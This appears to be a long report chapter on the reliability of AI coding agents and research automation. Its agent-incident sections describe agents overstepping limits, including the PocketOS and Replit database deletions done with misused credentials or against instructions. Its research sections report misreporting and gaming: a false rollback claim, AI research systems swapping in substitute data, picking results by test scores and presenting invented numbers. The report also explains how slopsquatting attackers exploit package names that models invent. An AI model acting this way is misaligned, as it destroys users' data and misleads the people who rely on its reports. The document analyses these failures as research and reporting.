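These results can be reconciled with the poor benchmark scores. Developers choose which jobs to give an agent, and they repair or discard bad output before merging it, so the field studies measure the agent and its user together. The studies also mainly count problems that are easy to detect. A pattern search can find a password in the code, but a missing permission check often leaves no pattern, and a change is reverted only after somebody notices a problem. Kraishan's count may also include reverts of other changes, because it relies on the commit messages of later edits to the same file.

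Accepted AI-written code from 2025 was about as good as human code, judged by the faults that reviewers and tools can see. The number of hidden faults in it is still unknown, and newer agents may do better or worse. Even at the same rate of high-risk faults per line, a team that uses agents to write three times as much code will have three times as many of these faults, and will need reviewers who can keep up.

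### Packages that do not exist

Most programs rely on packages, ready-made code that developers download from a public registry. The main registries are PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. Models sometimes generate instructions to install a package that does not exist. This failure is normally visible and fairly harmless, because the installation command returns an error.

Installing a package that a model has invented normally fails, but an attacker can make the installation succeed. Some package registries let anyone with an email address register an unused name, and they don't review first uploads. The attacker asks a model for code many times, notes the package names it invents and uploads malicious packages under those names. When a developer later follows the model's suggestion, the package installs without an error and the attacker's code runs on the developer's machine. Security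 researchers call this slopsquatting.

In the first large study, Spracklen and colleagues had 16 models from 2023 and 2024 write 576,000 code samples. On average, 5.2% of the packages named by commercial models and 21.7% of those named by open models did not exist. In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) put the same questions to five models released between October 2025 and March 2026, then checked the package names against the live registries. The rates ranged from 3.6% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 5.0% for GPT-5.4-mini. DeepSeek V3.2, the only open-weight model, had a rate of 4.8%, so the large gap between open and commercial models had disappeared. But the best model of 2024 had already reached 3.6%, so the leading models had barely improved.

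All five models invented the same 104 names, and more than half of these were one character away from the name of a real package. An attacker who registers a shared name can reach customers of several model suppliers at once. Only 25 of the 2,282 invented names had been registered about six months later, and at least one of those packages contained malware. If the registered names come up as often as the other invented names, about one package mention in 2,000 would now lead to an invented name that someone has registered, though many of those registrations may be harmless.

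Churilov had also accidentally published the list of shared names, which allowed a test of whether publication attracts attackers. Publication had no detectable effect, but the test could have detected only a large one.

A gate that checks whether a package exists in the registry catches an invented name that nobody has registered, but lets through one that an attacker has already registered. This weakness may matter more than Churilov's rates of 3.6% to 5.0% suggest, because they count a name as invented only if no such package existed when the model produced it. According to *Names Can Hurt* (2026), half of the names that small, locally run models invented already existed on PyPI as low-quality squats or lookalikes. On the other hand, the five models Churilov tested had no tools, and an agent that searches the registry before choosing a package would probably invent fewer names.

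### The PocketOS deletion

Bad code and bad packages pass through several stages before they do harm. An agent with the right credentials can skip those stages, as one did at PocketOS on Friday, 24 April 2026. PocketOS is a small company that makes booking, payment and customer-record software for car rental businesses. Crane gives the founder's account in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

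The agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in staging when it found that its login details didn't match the ones the system expected. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a virtual disk at the company's cloud provider, Railway, though nobody had asked it to delete anything.

To do that, it needed an API token, a string of characters that gives a program access to a service. It searched the files and found a token in one unrelated to the task. Crane had created this token to add and remove web domains and did not know that it also allowed deletions across the whole account.

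The agent then sent Railway a single deletion request. Railway's system deleted the volume, which held the production database, without asking for confirmation. Crane says this took nine seconds. The deletion also erased the backups because Railway stored them on the same volume. The newest copy PocketOS could find was three months old.

No software malfunctioned. The request had a valid token and the correct format, so Railway's system treated it like a request from any deployment script, checking only whether the sender had permission.

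Railway's account matches most of this. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab disputes Crane's claim that customers could not limit what a token does. Narrower tokens existed, but Railway's set-up process did not make the choice obvious, and the easiest route produced a token with too much access. Abdelwahab also explains that someone who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, whereas a deletion requested by a program took effect at once. Another customer had encountered the same difference after losing a volume on about 13 April. In the support thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a Railway employee pointed to documentation that described such deletions as permanent.

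When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and it listed the rules it had broken, including one against destructive commands. The press treated this as a confession, but Live Science's *I violated every principle I was given* notes that models generate such text from patterns in their training data and from the conversation in front of them. The explanation is plausible, but the agent wrote it after the event for an unhappy user, so it is weak evidence of what led to the deletion. It is better evidence of which rules the agent had been given, since Crane says the ones it listed match Cursor's published instructions and PocketOS's own. The agent therefore probably had a written rule against destructive commands and deleted the volume anyway.

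On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect rental cars and the rental companies had no record of them. Crane restored the three-month-old backup and spent the day helping PocketOS's customers rebuild bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* describes a 30-hour outage, but in Crane's post, 30 hours is how long PocketOS had been waiting to learn whether Railway could recover the data. The service was running again by then, with about three months of records missing.

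Railway recovered the data. Crane announced the recovery on 27 April, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026). Railway keeps off-site copies in case of disasters such as a data-centre fire, and Abdelwahab writes that the customer got everything back. Railway has since extended the 48-hour undo period to requests from programs.

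PocketOS was lucky that the agent deleted a whole volume. Another Railway customer later erased data inside a database, leaving the volume in place, and asked for the same recovery. A reply in the support thread (*accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*) called this a very different case, because the safeguards that saved PocketOS are for events such as the loss of a whole volume.

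### Similar deletions elsewhere

In July 2025, an agent on the coding platform Replit deleted a live database belonging to the investor Jason Lemkin, who had told it to make no changes. It then wrongly told him that a rollback could not restore the data.

The developer Alexey Grigorev lost the system behind his online courses on 26 February 2026, according to the AI Incident Database. He was using Claude Code to update a new website, as Nolan reports in *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (2026). The agent worked with Terraform, a program that creates and removes cloud systems and keeps a file recording which ones it manages. The agent replaced the current file with an older one, and Grigorev did not notice. A command meant to remove duplicates then removed the entire production system, including the database and its automatic backups. Amazon's cloud division restored a hidden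 backup within 24 hours, according to a retelling on the website BestHub.

In both cases, as at PocketOS, the agent had valid access to a live database and the data at first seemed lost for good. Grigorev also had a chance to stop the command. Writing as alexeyondata in *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, he recalls that he let it run because he believed it would remove only the new duplicates. His approval gave no protection because he had the same false picture of the system that the agent was acting on.

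Agents still make such mistakes with ordinary files. A more recent SC Media UK report is headlined *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions*. A junction is a folder that points to another folder, so a program that empties the junction can delete files in the other folder. These reports don't show how often agents delete the wrong files, because people don't report sessions in which nothing went wrong.

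### Amazon and the question of cause

The Financial Times attributed a 13-hour interruption at Amazon's cloud division in December 2025 to Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent. Amazon replied the next day that the cause was user error, not AI, and that someone had misconfigured a role, which is a set of permissions that a person or program can use. It called the event extremely limited, saying that it affected only a tool for tracking cloud spending in one of 39 regions and that no customers had inquired about it. Amazon also denied the newspaper's report of a second event at the division.

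The two accounts could both be right. Amazon has explained why the damaging change was possible but not who or what made it, so Kiro could have made it using a role that should never have allowed it. The PocketOS deletion also had two causes, since it would have been prevented if the token had been narrower or if the agent had stopped to ask about the mismatch.

Amazon also argues that the same thing could happen with any developer tool or by hand. This is true, but it does not establish whether agents make it more likely. To find out, Amazon would have to compare how often agents and engineers with the same permissions make damaging changes, which it cannot do from a single incident. Amazon also has a commercial interest in the answer because it sells Kiro to other businesses.

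In March 2026, a leaked Amazon memo linked "Gen-AI assisted changes" to a run of recent incidents. Amazon answered that only one involved AI and that none involved AI-written code. The two statements are partly compatible because the memo's phrase can cover more than AI-written code. For example, an engineer who types a command on a model's bad advice has made an AI-assisted change without any AI-written code. The number of incidents involving AI remains in dispute, and outsiders would need Amazon's internal incident reports to settle it.

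Even a reliable count of incidents involving AI would need to be compared with AI's share of all changes. If AI contributed to 75% of a company's changes and made no difference to their quality, about 75% of the incidents those changes caused would still involve AI.

Faulty permissions are well established as the cause of the December event, because Amazon names them. Kiro's part is plausible but rests on the newspaper's reporting. The public evidence for March establishes only that AI had some part in one incident. Neither case shows that AI-written code caused an outage. After the December event, Amazon made peer review mandatory for production access.

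## Research: labelling, analysis, citation and proof

A wrong number in a research paper can go uncorrected for years because few readers repeat the work, whereas customers often notice when a company deploys faulty code.

Suppose a political scientist wants to know whether one party's politicians insult people online more often than another's, and has collected 100,000 posts from each party. One model searches for earlier studies. Another labels whether each post contains a personal insult. A third writes the code that computes the statistics, and a fourth drafts the paper. The journal's reviewers may use a model too.

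The damage from a model's mistake depends on the stage of research where it happens. A literature search that misses a relevant study leaves no visible gap in its results, so the researcher may repeat a flaw that others have already found. Wrong labels change the data, and the percentage calculated from them looks like any other in the paper. A bug in the analysis code can reverse a result even when every label is right. A drafting model can cite a paper that does not exist or report an experiment that nobody ran. Reviewers usually read only the finished paper, so they have little chance of catching a mistake in the labels or the code.

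### How wrong labels produce a finding

Suppose that 10% of the posts from each party truly contain an insult. The model's sensitivity is the share of insulting posts that it flags, and its specificity is the share of harmless posts that it leaves alone. If the true rate is p, the model reports a rate of

p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity)

For party A, the model has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%. It correctly flags 9% of all posts (90% of the 10% that should be flagged) and wrongly flags another 4.5% (5% of the other 90%), so the measured share is 13.5%. As in alert triage, a low false-alarm rate produces many false alarms because harmless cases are much more common.

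Party B's politicians are more sarcastic, and the model more often mistakes their harmless jokes for insults. Its sensitivity is still 90%, but its specificity falls to 90%. It now reports an insult rate of 18%, made up of 9% true positives and 9% false positives. The study concludes that party B insults people a third more often than party A, although the true rates are the same.

Collecting more posts makes this worse. With 100,000 posts per party, the usual 95% margin of error is about 0.2 percentage points on each figure, so a gap of 4.5 points looks conclusive. The problem is also hard to spot from the model's accuracy, which is 94.5% on party A's posts and 90% on party B's.

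If the model had made mistakes at the same rates in both groups, its errors would have shrunk real differences between them without creating false ones. With 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity in both groups, true rates of 10% and 20% would be measured as 13.5% and 22%, a gap of 8.5 points instead of 10. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) draws the same distinction between random error, which weakens associations, and systematic error, which pushes results in one direction.

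Researchers usually relate labels to other variables with a regression. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) states that the regression's estimates are unbiased only if the labelling errors average zero for every combination of those variables. Models are likely to violate this condition in different ways, because even leading models disagree about many labels. *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026) found that some models are too lenient and others too neutral. A researcher who switches models mid-project, perhaps because the supplier has retired the old one, could therefore reverse a finding without changing the analysis.

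### How often the conclusion changes

Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how often labelling errors lead to wrong conclusions. They collected 37 labelling tasks from 21 datasets. One task was to decide whether a sentence in a British party manifesto leans left or right on economics. Humans had already labelled all the texts. Eighteen models labelled them again, using at least five versions of the instructions for each task, which produced 13 million labels.

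The researchers then posed 2,361 questions, such as whether Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing sentences than Labour ones. They answered each question with the human labels and again with each model's labels, checking each time whether the difference was statistically significant (too large for chance to explain easily).

GPT-4o, the best of the models, produced a significant difference in 26% of the cases where the human labels showed none. It missed 32% of the differences that the human labels showed and reversed the direction of another 4%. The overall error rate, which gives equal weight to questions with and without a real difference, was 31% for GPT-4o and 50% for the smallest models. Labels assigned at random would give an error rate of 53%, only slightly worse than the smallest models.

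Some combinations of model and instructions scored 0.93 out of 1 on F1, a common measure of labelling accuracy, but still led to the wrong conclusion half the time. Models were less reliable at estimating the size of an effect than at detecting it. When GPT-4o correctly found a significant difference, its estimate was within 10% of the true size only 2.7% of the time.

The name "LLM hacking" comes from p-hacking, the practice of trying one analysis after another until something looks significant. Baumann and colleagues use it for both honest mistakes and deliberate manipulation. Manipulating results this way is easy. For 94% of the questions with no real difference, at least one combination of model and instructions produced a statistically significant one. With only the seven best models, this was still true for about 70%.

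The 31% probably overstates how often the models mislead researchers in practice. The study counts a conclusion as wrong whenever it crosses the threshold for statistical significance, even if little else has changed, and error rates were highest near that threshold. A second team of human labellers would also have changed some of those results. But the researchers discarded texts on which their human labellers disagreed, which made labelling easier for the models than it would be in a real study. Newer models surely label more accurately than GPT-4o, but they can still make more mistakes on one group than on another.

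### Correcting the model with hand labels

The political scientist can measure the model's bias and remove it. She draws a random sample of n posts from each party, labels them by hand and works out how far her labels differ from the model's on those posts. She then adds the average difference to the model's average over all N posts:

corrected rate = (1/N) Σ f(xᵢ) + (1/n) Σ (yⱼ − f(xⱼ))

Here f(x) is the model's label for a post and y is the human label, each 1 for an insult and 0 otherwise. Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced this method, called prediction-powered inference, in *Science* in 2023. It makes no assumption about how good the model is. *Revisiting inference after prediction* (2023) found that it keeps false positives and margins of error at their stated levels, whereas using the model's uncorrected predictions generally does not.

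In the example, she labels 500 posts from each party. On average, her labels show 3.5 points fewer insults than the model's for party A and 8 points fewer for party B. Subtracting these differences from the model's figures gives 10 for both parties (13.5 − 3.5 and 18 − 8), so the false gap disappears. Any particular sample will differ slightly from these figures.

| | Party A | Party B |
|---|---|---|
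| True rate | 10% | 10% |
| Model's rate | 13.5% | 18% |
| Average human-minus-model difference | −3.5 points | −8 points |
| Corrected rate | 10% | 10% |
| Margin of error, 500 hand labels alone | ±2.6 points | ±2.6 points |
| Margin of error, corrected | ±2.0 points | ±2.7 points |
| Margin of error, corrected with the best weight | ±1.8 points | ±2.1 points |

For party B, the corrected rate has a slightly wider margin of error than 500 hand labels alone would give, because the model makes so many mistakes there that its labels add more noise than information. A refinement multiplies the model's labels by a weight, usually below 1, in both parts of the formula. With the best weight, the model's 100,000 labels add about as much precision as 600 extra hand labels for party A and 300 for party B. This saves her a useful amount of hand labelling, but far less than she may have hoped.

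Even with the best weights, the margin of error on the difference between the parties is about 2.7 points, so a real gap of two points would usually go undetected. Baumann and colleagues saw the same trade-off when they tested 21 remedies. One correction of this type brought false discoveries down to the expected 5% with as few as 100 hand labels, but corrections also raised the share of real effects missed, by up to 60 percentage points. Mixing hand labels with the model's without a correction left false discoveries at 30% to 38%. On average, using 1,000 hand labels alone gave the lowest overall error rate, about 20%.

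*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends that experts label 5% to 10% of the texts. A percentage is a poor guide, though, because precision depends mainly on the number of hand labels. In a collection of 2,000 posts like party A's, 5% is 100 posts, which leaves a margin of error of about four percentage points either way. In the collection of 100,000, 5% would mean labelling 5,000 posts.

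The correction fails if the hand-labelled sample is not random, for example if she skipped the posts she found confusing. It also assumes the human labels are correct, so if she also misreads party B's sarcasm, the bias remains. A sample she labelled in spring is of little use for correcting labels on autumn posts if politicians' language or the model has changed since.

A subtler mistake is to pool the two samples and apply one correction to both parties. The average difference across the pooled sample is −5.75 points, so the correction turns 13.5% and 18% into 7.75% and 12.25%. This corrects the overall average but leaves the false gap of 4.5 points between the parties unchanged.

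### Errors in the analysis code

Wrong analysis code can do as much damage as wrong labels, and it may be even harder to detect. *Agentic coding without the cloud* (2026) had open-weight models prepare data from a long-running survey, for example by combining answer categories and renaming variables, and then ran simple regressions on the results. The best model, Gemma 4 31B, gave exactly the right answer every time.

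The worst model, Ministral 3 14B, wrote scripts that ran without warnings and produced normal-looking variables, but one script recoded a variable wrongly. In the correct data, one economic-activity group earned £38.64 less than the other at age 32, but in the model's version it earned £10.60 more. The researchers found the errors only by comparing the model's data cell by cell with a correct version, which a real study would not have. A researcher can at least recode a few dozen records by hand and compare the results, although that could easily miss a mistake in a rare category.

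### References that do not exist

A fabricated reference often combines the names of real scholars with a title none of them wrote. Fabricated references are among the easier model errors to count because a publication either exists or does not.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, searched scholarly databases for 111 million references from 2.5 million papers. Some real references never match because of typing errors or obscure sources, so the researchers took the share of unmatched references before ChatGPT as a baseline and attributed the later excess to AI. By August 2025, the excess was 0.39% of references on arXiv, the main preprint server for physics, mathematics and computer science. It was 0.27% in PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical journal articles, and 1.91% on SSRN, which hosts social science preprints. The fabrications were spread thinly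 over many papers.

A second large study found far fewer fabricated references. According to *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026), Topaz and colleagues identified 4,046 in biomedical papers. About one paper in 2,828 contained at least one in 2023, one in 458 in 2025, and one in 277 in early 2026. The PubMed Central papers in the other study have about 51 references each, so an excess of 0.27% means roughly one fabrication for every seven papers, dozens of times the rate Topaz and colleagues found.

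The gap comes at least partly from the difference in methods. A count of identified fabrications misses those that nobody could confirm, while an estimate based on unmatched references also picks up any other change in what researchers cite. The sharp rise in fabricated references since 2023 is well established, but how common they are remains uncertain.

Smaller studies show how easily fabricated references can be miscounted. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors* (2026) corrects its own first version, which reported that 17% of references in surveys of AI research were fabricated. Most of these apparent fabrications came from errors in extracting the references, and a recount from the papers' source files gave about 0.14%. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) examined papers on computing education and confirmed only 30 of 464 suspicious references as fabrications. Even so, confirmed fabrications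 at one conference rose from 3 in 2025 to 17 in 2026.

Fabricated references also appear in papers by language-model researchers. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, found nearly 300 papers with at least one fabricated reference at three leading language-technology conferences. The share of papers affected rose from 0.28% in 2024 to 2.59% in 2025, according to *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026).

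Most fabricated references get past existing checks. Zhao and colleagues estimate that arXiv's moderators miss 79% of them. They also found that 85% of the suspect references in bioRxiv preprints remained in the journal versions after peer review.

A check that looks up every reference would catch most invented ones with little effort. But it has the same weakness as checking whether a software package exists. Once a published paper cites an invented reference, Google Scholar may list it as a real work, and later lookups will find it. The check also passes real papers that don't support the claim they are cited for. Zhao and colleagues consider this the more common problem, and catching it requires someone to read the cited paper.

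### Systems that do the whole study

Some systems use models at every stage to turn a research question into a finished paper. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) tested two of them, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2. The systems had to sort strings of coloured shapes by a hidden rule. The researchers had invented the rule, so the models could not have seen it in training.

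In one experiment, Luo and colleagues secretly mislabelled 20% or 30% of the test items, so an honest method could score only about 80% or 70%. The AI Scientist v2 reported scores between 97% and 100% in four of its 20 runs. It had replaced the supplied data with a smaller set or with data it made up, rather than looking at the test labels, and some of the finished papers did not mention the substitution.

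Another experiment tested how the systems choose which result to report. In machine learning, researchers develop a method on one set of data and keep a separate test set for a single final check. If they try many methods on the test set and report the best one, some of its score will be due to luck. Luo and colleagues gave each system five candidate studies, then swapped the test scores so that the candidate with the worst development results had the best test score. The AI Scientist v2 chose that candidate in 49% of trials, compared with none before the swap. Agent Laboratory chose it in 10%, up from 1%.

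Readers of the finished paper have almost no way to spot such problems. A model that audited the papers alone was right 51% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. When it also had the logs and code, it was right 74% of the time, but it wrongly flagged 30% of the sound projects. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery* (2026) reports figures of 54% and 82% from a newer version of the study. The researchers planted some of the flaws, and those may be easier to find than natural ones.

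*SciIntegrity-Bench* (2026) tests what such agents do when they cannot complete a task honestly. It cites log studies in which an agent whose experiment had crashed generated placeholder data, then reported results as if the analysis had worked. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery* reports that 34% of the benchmark's 231 runs produced failed or flawed outputs. The tasks were designed as traps, so the rate in ordinary research is presumably lower. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery* also describes a less artificial trial by Beel and colleagues, in which five of twelve experiments failed to run and four of the seven resulting manuscripts contained wrong or invented numbers.

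These trials mostly used models from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones probably fail less often. In *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026), the developers of The AI Scientist advise against taking its papers at face value and suggest treating them as hints of promising ideas.

Passing review is weak evidence that an AI-written paper is sound. In Trehan and Chopra's *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (2026), three of four attempts at automated research failed, and the agents sometimes declared success despite obvious failures. The fourth produced a paper that passed both human and AI review at an experimental conference for AI authors. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery* cites a test in which AI reviewers accepted up to 82% of papers fabricated to deceive them.

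*FARS* (2026), in which the developers of another system describe 166 machine-written papers, sets a stricter standard for review. Reviewers compare each manuscript with its code, logs and raw data, and they count a table as a violation if it contradicts the logs or they cannot trace it to any file. This takes longer than reading the paper alone, but it covers the stages where Luo and colleagues found the problems.

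### Proofs that a program checks

Mathematics has a much stronger check. A proof assistant is a program in which people or models write definitions, theorems and proofs in a formal language. The most widely discussed is Lean. Its kernel, a small core program, checks that every step follows from the axioms, the definitions and the earlier steps. If any step does not, Lean rejects the proof, regardless of who or what wrote it. A valid proof step has a complete specification, unlike a harmless alert or an insulting post.

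Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes the largest example so far. The classification of finite simple groups lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The original proof takes up about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians. Staff at Axiom Math directed dozens of AI agents, which produced a Lean version of 43.1 million lines in 24 days. No person could read that much code closely, but Lean checks that the steps are valid, so nobody has to read it for that purpose.

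The work also exposed mistakes in the human literature. Most were minor, such as typing errors and missing conditions, but Axiom lists 34 noteworthy deviations from the published record that its team had to resolve. The most substantial concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, which Cureton, Ilin and colleagues proved by a different route, as they explain in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*.

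### What the check leaves open

Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement means what the mathematician intended. *…and the proof is checked in Lean*, a November 2026 post on Xena, a blog about Lean, gives a simple example. By Fermat's Last Theorem, no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. A natural translation into Lean uses its type of natural numbers, which includes zero. The translated statement is false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

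A false formal statement would be noticed because nobody could prove it. A statement that is too weak is more dangerous because its proof goes through. *Lecture 6 — Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean*, from a university course, warns of vacuous statements, whose conditions nothing can satisfy. For example, no prime number is divisible by 4, so Lean will accept a proof of almost anything about "every prime number divisible by 4".

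Checking the statement can be a large job in itself. The Lean version of the classification depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, including those of the 26 exceptional groups that fit no family. The Xena post's writer had not met anyone who claimed to have checked these definitions carefully, and considers the existence of the proof the best evidence that they are right. The proof is good evidence that no group is missing from the list, because a missing group would make the theorem false, but it is weaker evidence that the list has no extra entries if the formal statement says only that every finite simple group is on the list.

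A Lean file may also prove less than readers assume. OpenAI supplied Lean code with 290 of the results it released in October 2026, but for about 38 of them the code does not state the paper's main theorem. In one case it covers only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed that the code always covered the main theorem, but a reader who sees "checked in Lean" next to a paper could easily assume that it does. The three manuscripts that OpenAI withdrew over a sign error had no Lean code.

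Even when the formal statement is right, the written proof can differ from the formal one. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) shows that this happened with OpenAI's proof about the equations of fluid flow. A model that translates a written argument into Lean succeeds as soon as Lean accepts the result, so it may repair or replace a faulty step. The theorem is still proved, but a mathematician who learns the method from the paper may build on an argument that nobody has checked.

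The checker can have bugs too. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers. Lean accepted it because of a bug in its kernel. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) explains that a week-old version of a separately written checker also accepted it, because of an unrelated bug. Lean's developers released a fix soon after someone reduced the disproof to a small example.

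In October, Lean added four more checkers and a command that runs a proof through all of them (de Moura, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, 2026). One of the four, con-leche, comes with a proof that it cannot accept a contradiction, though bugs in the software that compiles and runs it could still cause errors. Claude wrote con-leche and its proof under close human supervision.

Rerunning a check can also take more computing power than most mathematicians have. Anthropic asked Xena's writer to examine its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. His computer ran out of memory, and he could compile the code only after the company lent him a machine with 500 gigabytes.

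In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) recalls that mathematicians turned to con-leche in November to check the AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Some had worried that an AI agent might exploit a bug in a checker instead of finding a real proof. Breitner has not yet seen an agent do this without being asked.

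## Dependence on the model provider

Most organisations rent their language models from a provider and use them through an API, an interface for sending requests and receiving answers. Their pipelines are exposed to the provider's outages, usage limits and prices. They also rely on the provider to keep the model's behaviour steady, keep the model on sale and keep allowing the customer to use it. Mathematicians, by contrast, can download Lean and run the same version for as long as they like.

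Usage limits can stop work as completely as an outage. Providers cap the number of requests or tokens that a customer can send in a minute, a day or a week. A security centre is most likely to reach its cap during an attack, when it most needs the model, because it might have to send the model fifty alerts a minute instead of the usual five.

API customers usually pay by the token, so their costs can rise even when prices stay the same. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (23 April 2026) notes that Claude Opus 4.7 tends to write more than its predecessor, which helps with hard problems but uses more tokens. If a new version writes 30% more to reach the same verdicts, a customer who paid $1,000 a month for output will pay $1,300.

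### How often the services fail

Providers publish their own availability, the percentage of time a service worked. Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT and Claude downtime* collected the figures for early September 2026 from the companies' status pages. Uptime Institute's *As AI models improve, availability lags behind* (2026) gives an earlier figure for Claude's API and calls it substandard for business use.

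| Service | 90 days to | Availability | Time lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude API | late April 2026 | 99.05% | 20.5 hours |
| Claude API | early September 2026 | 99.5% | 10.8 hours |
| Claude website | early September 2026 | 99.4% | 13.0 hours |
| ChatGPT | early September 2026 | 99.64% | 7.8 hours |
| OpenAI APIs | early September 2026 | 99.94% | 1.3 hours |

A service with 99.5% uptime is down for about 3.7 hours in an average month. That downtime hardly matters if the model drafts reports that can wait until the afternoon, but it matters a lot if the model triages security alerts. An outage can also cause damage that remains after service returns if it interrupts an agent halfway through a long task, when the agent has changed some files but not others.

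These figures are averages over many models and customers, so a pipeline that uses a single model may do better or worse. They may also overstate availability. On 4 September, OpenAI's status page showed 100% availability for its coding agent Codex over the previous 90 days, although the company had logged an incident affecting four Codex components the day before. The page may not have been updated yet, or partial failures may have little effect on the figure.

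Advanced Television's *AI risk surface has shifted* (2026) reports an analysis by Ookla, the company behind Downdetector, a website where people report that a service is not working. Ookla examined 471 days of US reports, from January 2025 to mid-April 2026, and counted a major disruption on any day when a service received more than ten times its median number of daily reports. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot had a combined six such days in the first quarter of 2025, 16 in the last quarter of that year and 51 in the first quarter of 2026.

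The rise from 6 to 51 probably overstates how much reliability worsened. Ookla calculated each service's median over the whole period, so a growing service crosses the threshold more easily later on. Suppose a service's median is 100 reports a day, but by the end of the period it has so many users that an ordinary day brings 500. A day with 1,000 reports then counts as a major disruption, though that is only twice the usual number.

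Claude accounted for 39 of the 51 days, and it had grown in this way. It drew almost no reports until mid-July 2025, so about 40% of the days used to calculate its median come from before that growth. Claude averaged 2,830 reports a day in March 2026, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Ookla* (2026). Its problems were still real, since Anthropic's own figures show about 20 hours of disruption in the 90 days to late April. ChatGPT, which was already widely used at the start of the period, had only two major disruption days in early 2026, and its median daily reports were lower in April 2026 than a year earlier.

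Downdetector also tends to miss the failures that matter most in a pipeline, because people file reports when a chat window stops responding but not when a program's requests fail overnight.

Several products from one provider can fail together. On 28 April 2026, a 78-minute fault affected Claude's website, its API, Claude Code and the version for government customers, according to Anthropic's *Claude.ai unavailable and elevated errors on the API* (2026). Staff who planned to paste urgent cases into the website whenever the API failed would have lost both at once.

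### The overlapping outages of 3 September 2026

On 3 September 2026, three competing providers had overlapping disruptions. Claude began returning errors at about 13:25 UTC, SpaceXAI's Grok failed at about 13:30, and OpenAI's ChatGPT and Codex followed at 14:43. Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) reports that Claude's disruption ended by 16:16 and that some Grok services were down for about three and a half hours. OpenAI applied a fix after 34 minutes, but its status page later recorded more errors, and it did not declare the incident over until 16:55.

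Claude and Grok may well have failed for the same reason. According to Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026), SpaceXAI blamed an outage at its computing centre in Memphis and apologised to unnamed "impacted compute partners". Anthropic may have been one of them, though neither company has confirmed it. ITPro's *Outages at OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI should be a wake-up call* notes that Anthropic had agreed to rent all the capacity of Colossus 1, a data centre owned by Musk's company. The two services also failed within minutes of each other. However, Anthropic has attributed its outage only to an "infrastructure issue", and it also uses several other companies' data centres.

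ChatGPT's failure is harder to connect to the others. OpenAI attributed it to a routing error, and the timing may have been a coincidence. Some people suggested that users locked out of Claude and Grok had moved to ChatGPT and overloaded it, but there is no public evidence for this. Others blamed Microsoft's Azure cloud, but Notebookcheck found no matching entry in Microsoft's incident history. CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* reports that users also complained about Gemini, though Google acknowledged no fault.

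Notebookcheck argues that the day shows why subscribing to a second provider is not a safe plan. The evidence is less clear for pipelines, because all the components OpenAI listed belonged to ChatGPT and Codex. A program that switched from Claude to OpenAI's API may have kept working throughout.

### How much a second provider helps

Suppose a company can switch instantly between two providers, each with 99.5% availability. In an average month of about 43,800 minutes, each provider is down for about 219 minutes. If their outages are independent, both are down at the same time for 0.5% of 0.5% of the month, or about one minute.

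Shared causes change this figure a great deal. If u is the share of time for which each provider is down, and s is the share of that downtime that they have in common, both are down for roughly

su + ((1 − s)u)²

of the time. The su covers shared outages, and the squared term covers coincidences. If a tenth of the downtime is shared, shared outages take up about 22 minutes a month and coincidences add just under one.

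| Share of downtime in common | Both providers down, per month |
|---|---|
| None | 1 minute |
| 1% | 3 minutes |
| 10% | 23 minutes |
| 50% | 110 minutes |
| All | 219 minutes |

If 10% of outages affect both providers, a second provider is still well worth having, since it cuts the time without any model from 3.7 hours to 23 minutes. The company should not expect the one minute it would get if outages were independent. A third provider would remove most of the time when separate outages happen to overlap, but it would not reduce the 22 minutes of shared outages if all three providers rely on the same data centre or network.

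The true share is above zero, but nobody outside the providers can calculate it because the companies do not publish full lists of what they depend on. *Overlapping AI Outages Expose an Enterprise Resilience Gap* (Tauschek, 2026) describes a faulty update at Google Cloud in June 2025 that spread around the world within seconds. It also disabled several services at Cloudflare, a separate company, because one of them stored its data with an outside supplier that went down with Google Cloud. In October 2025, a fault in Amazon's cloud disrupted ChatGPT and many other services.

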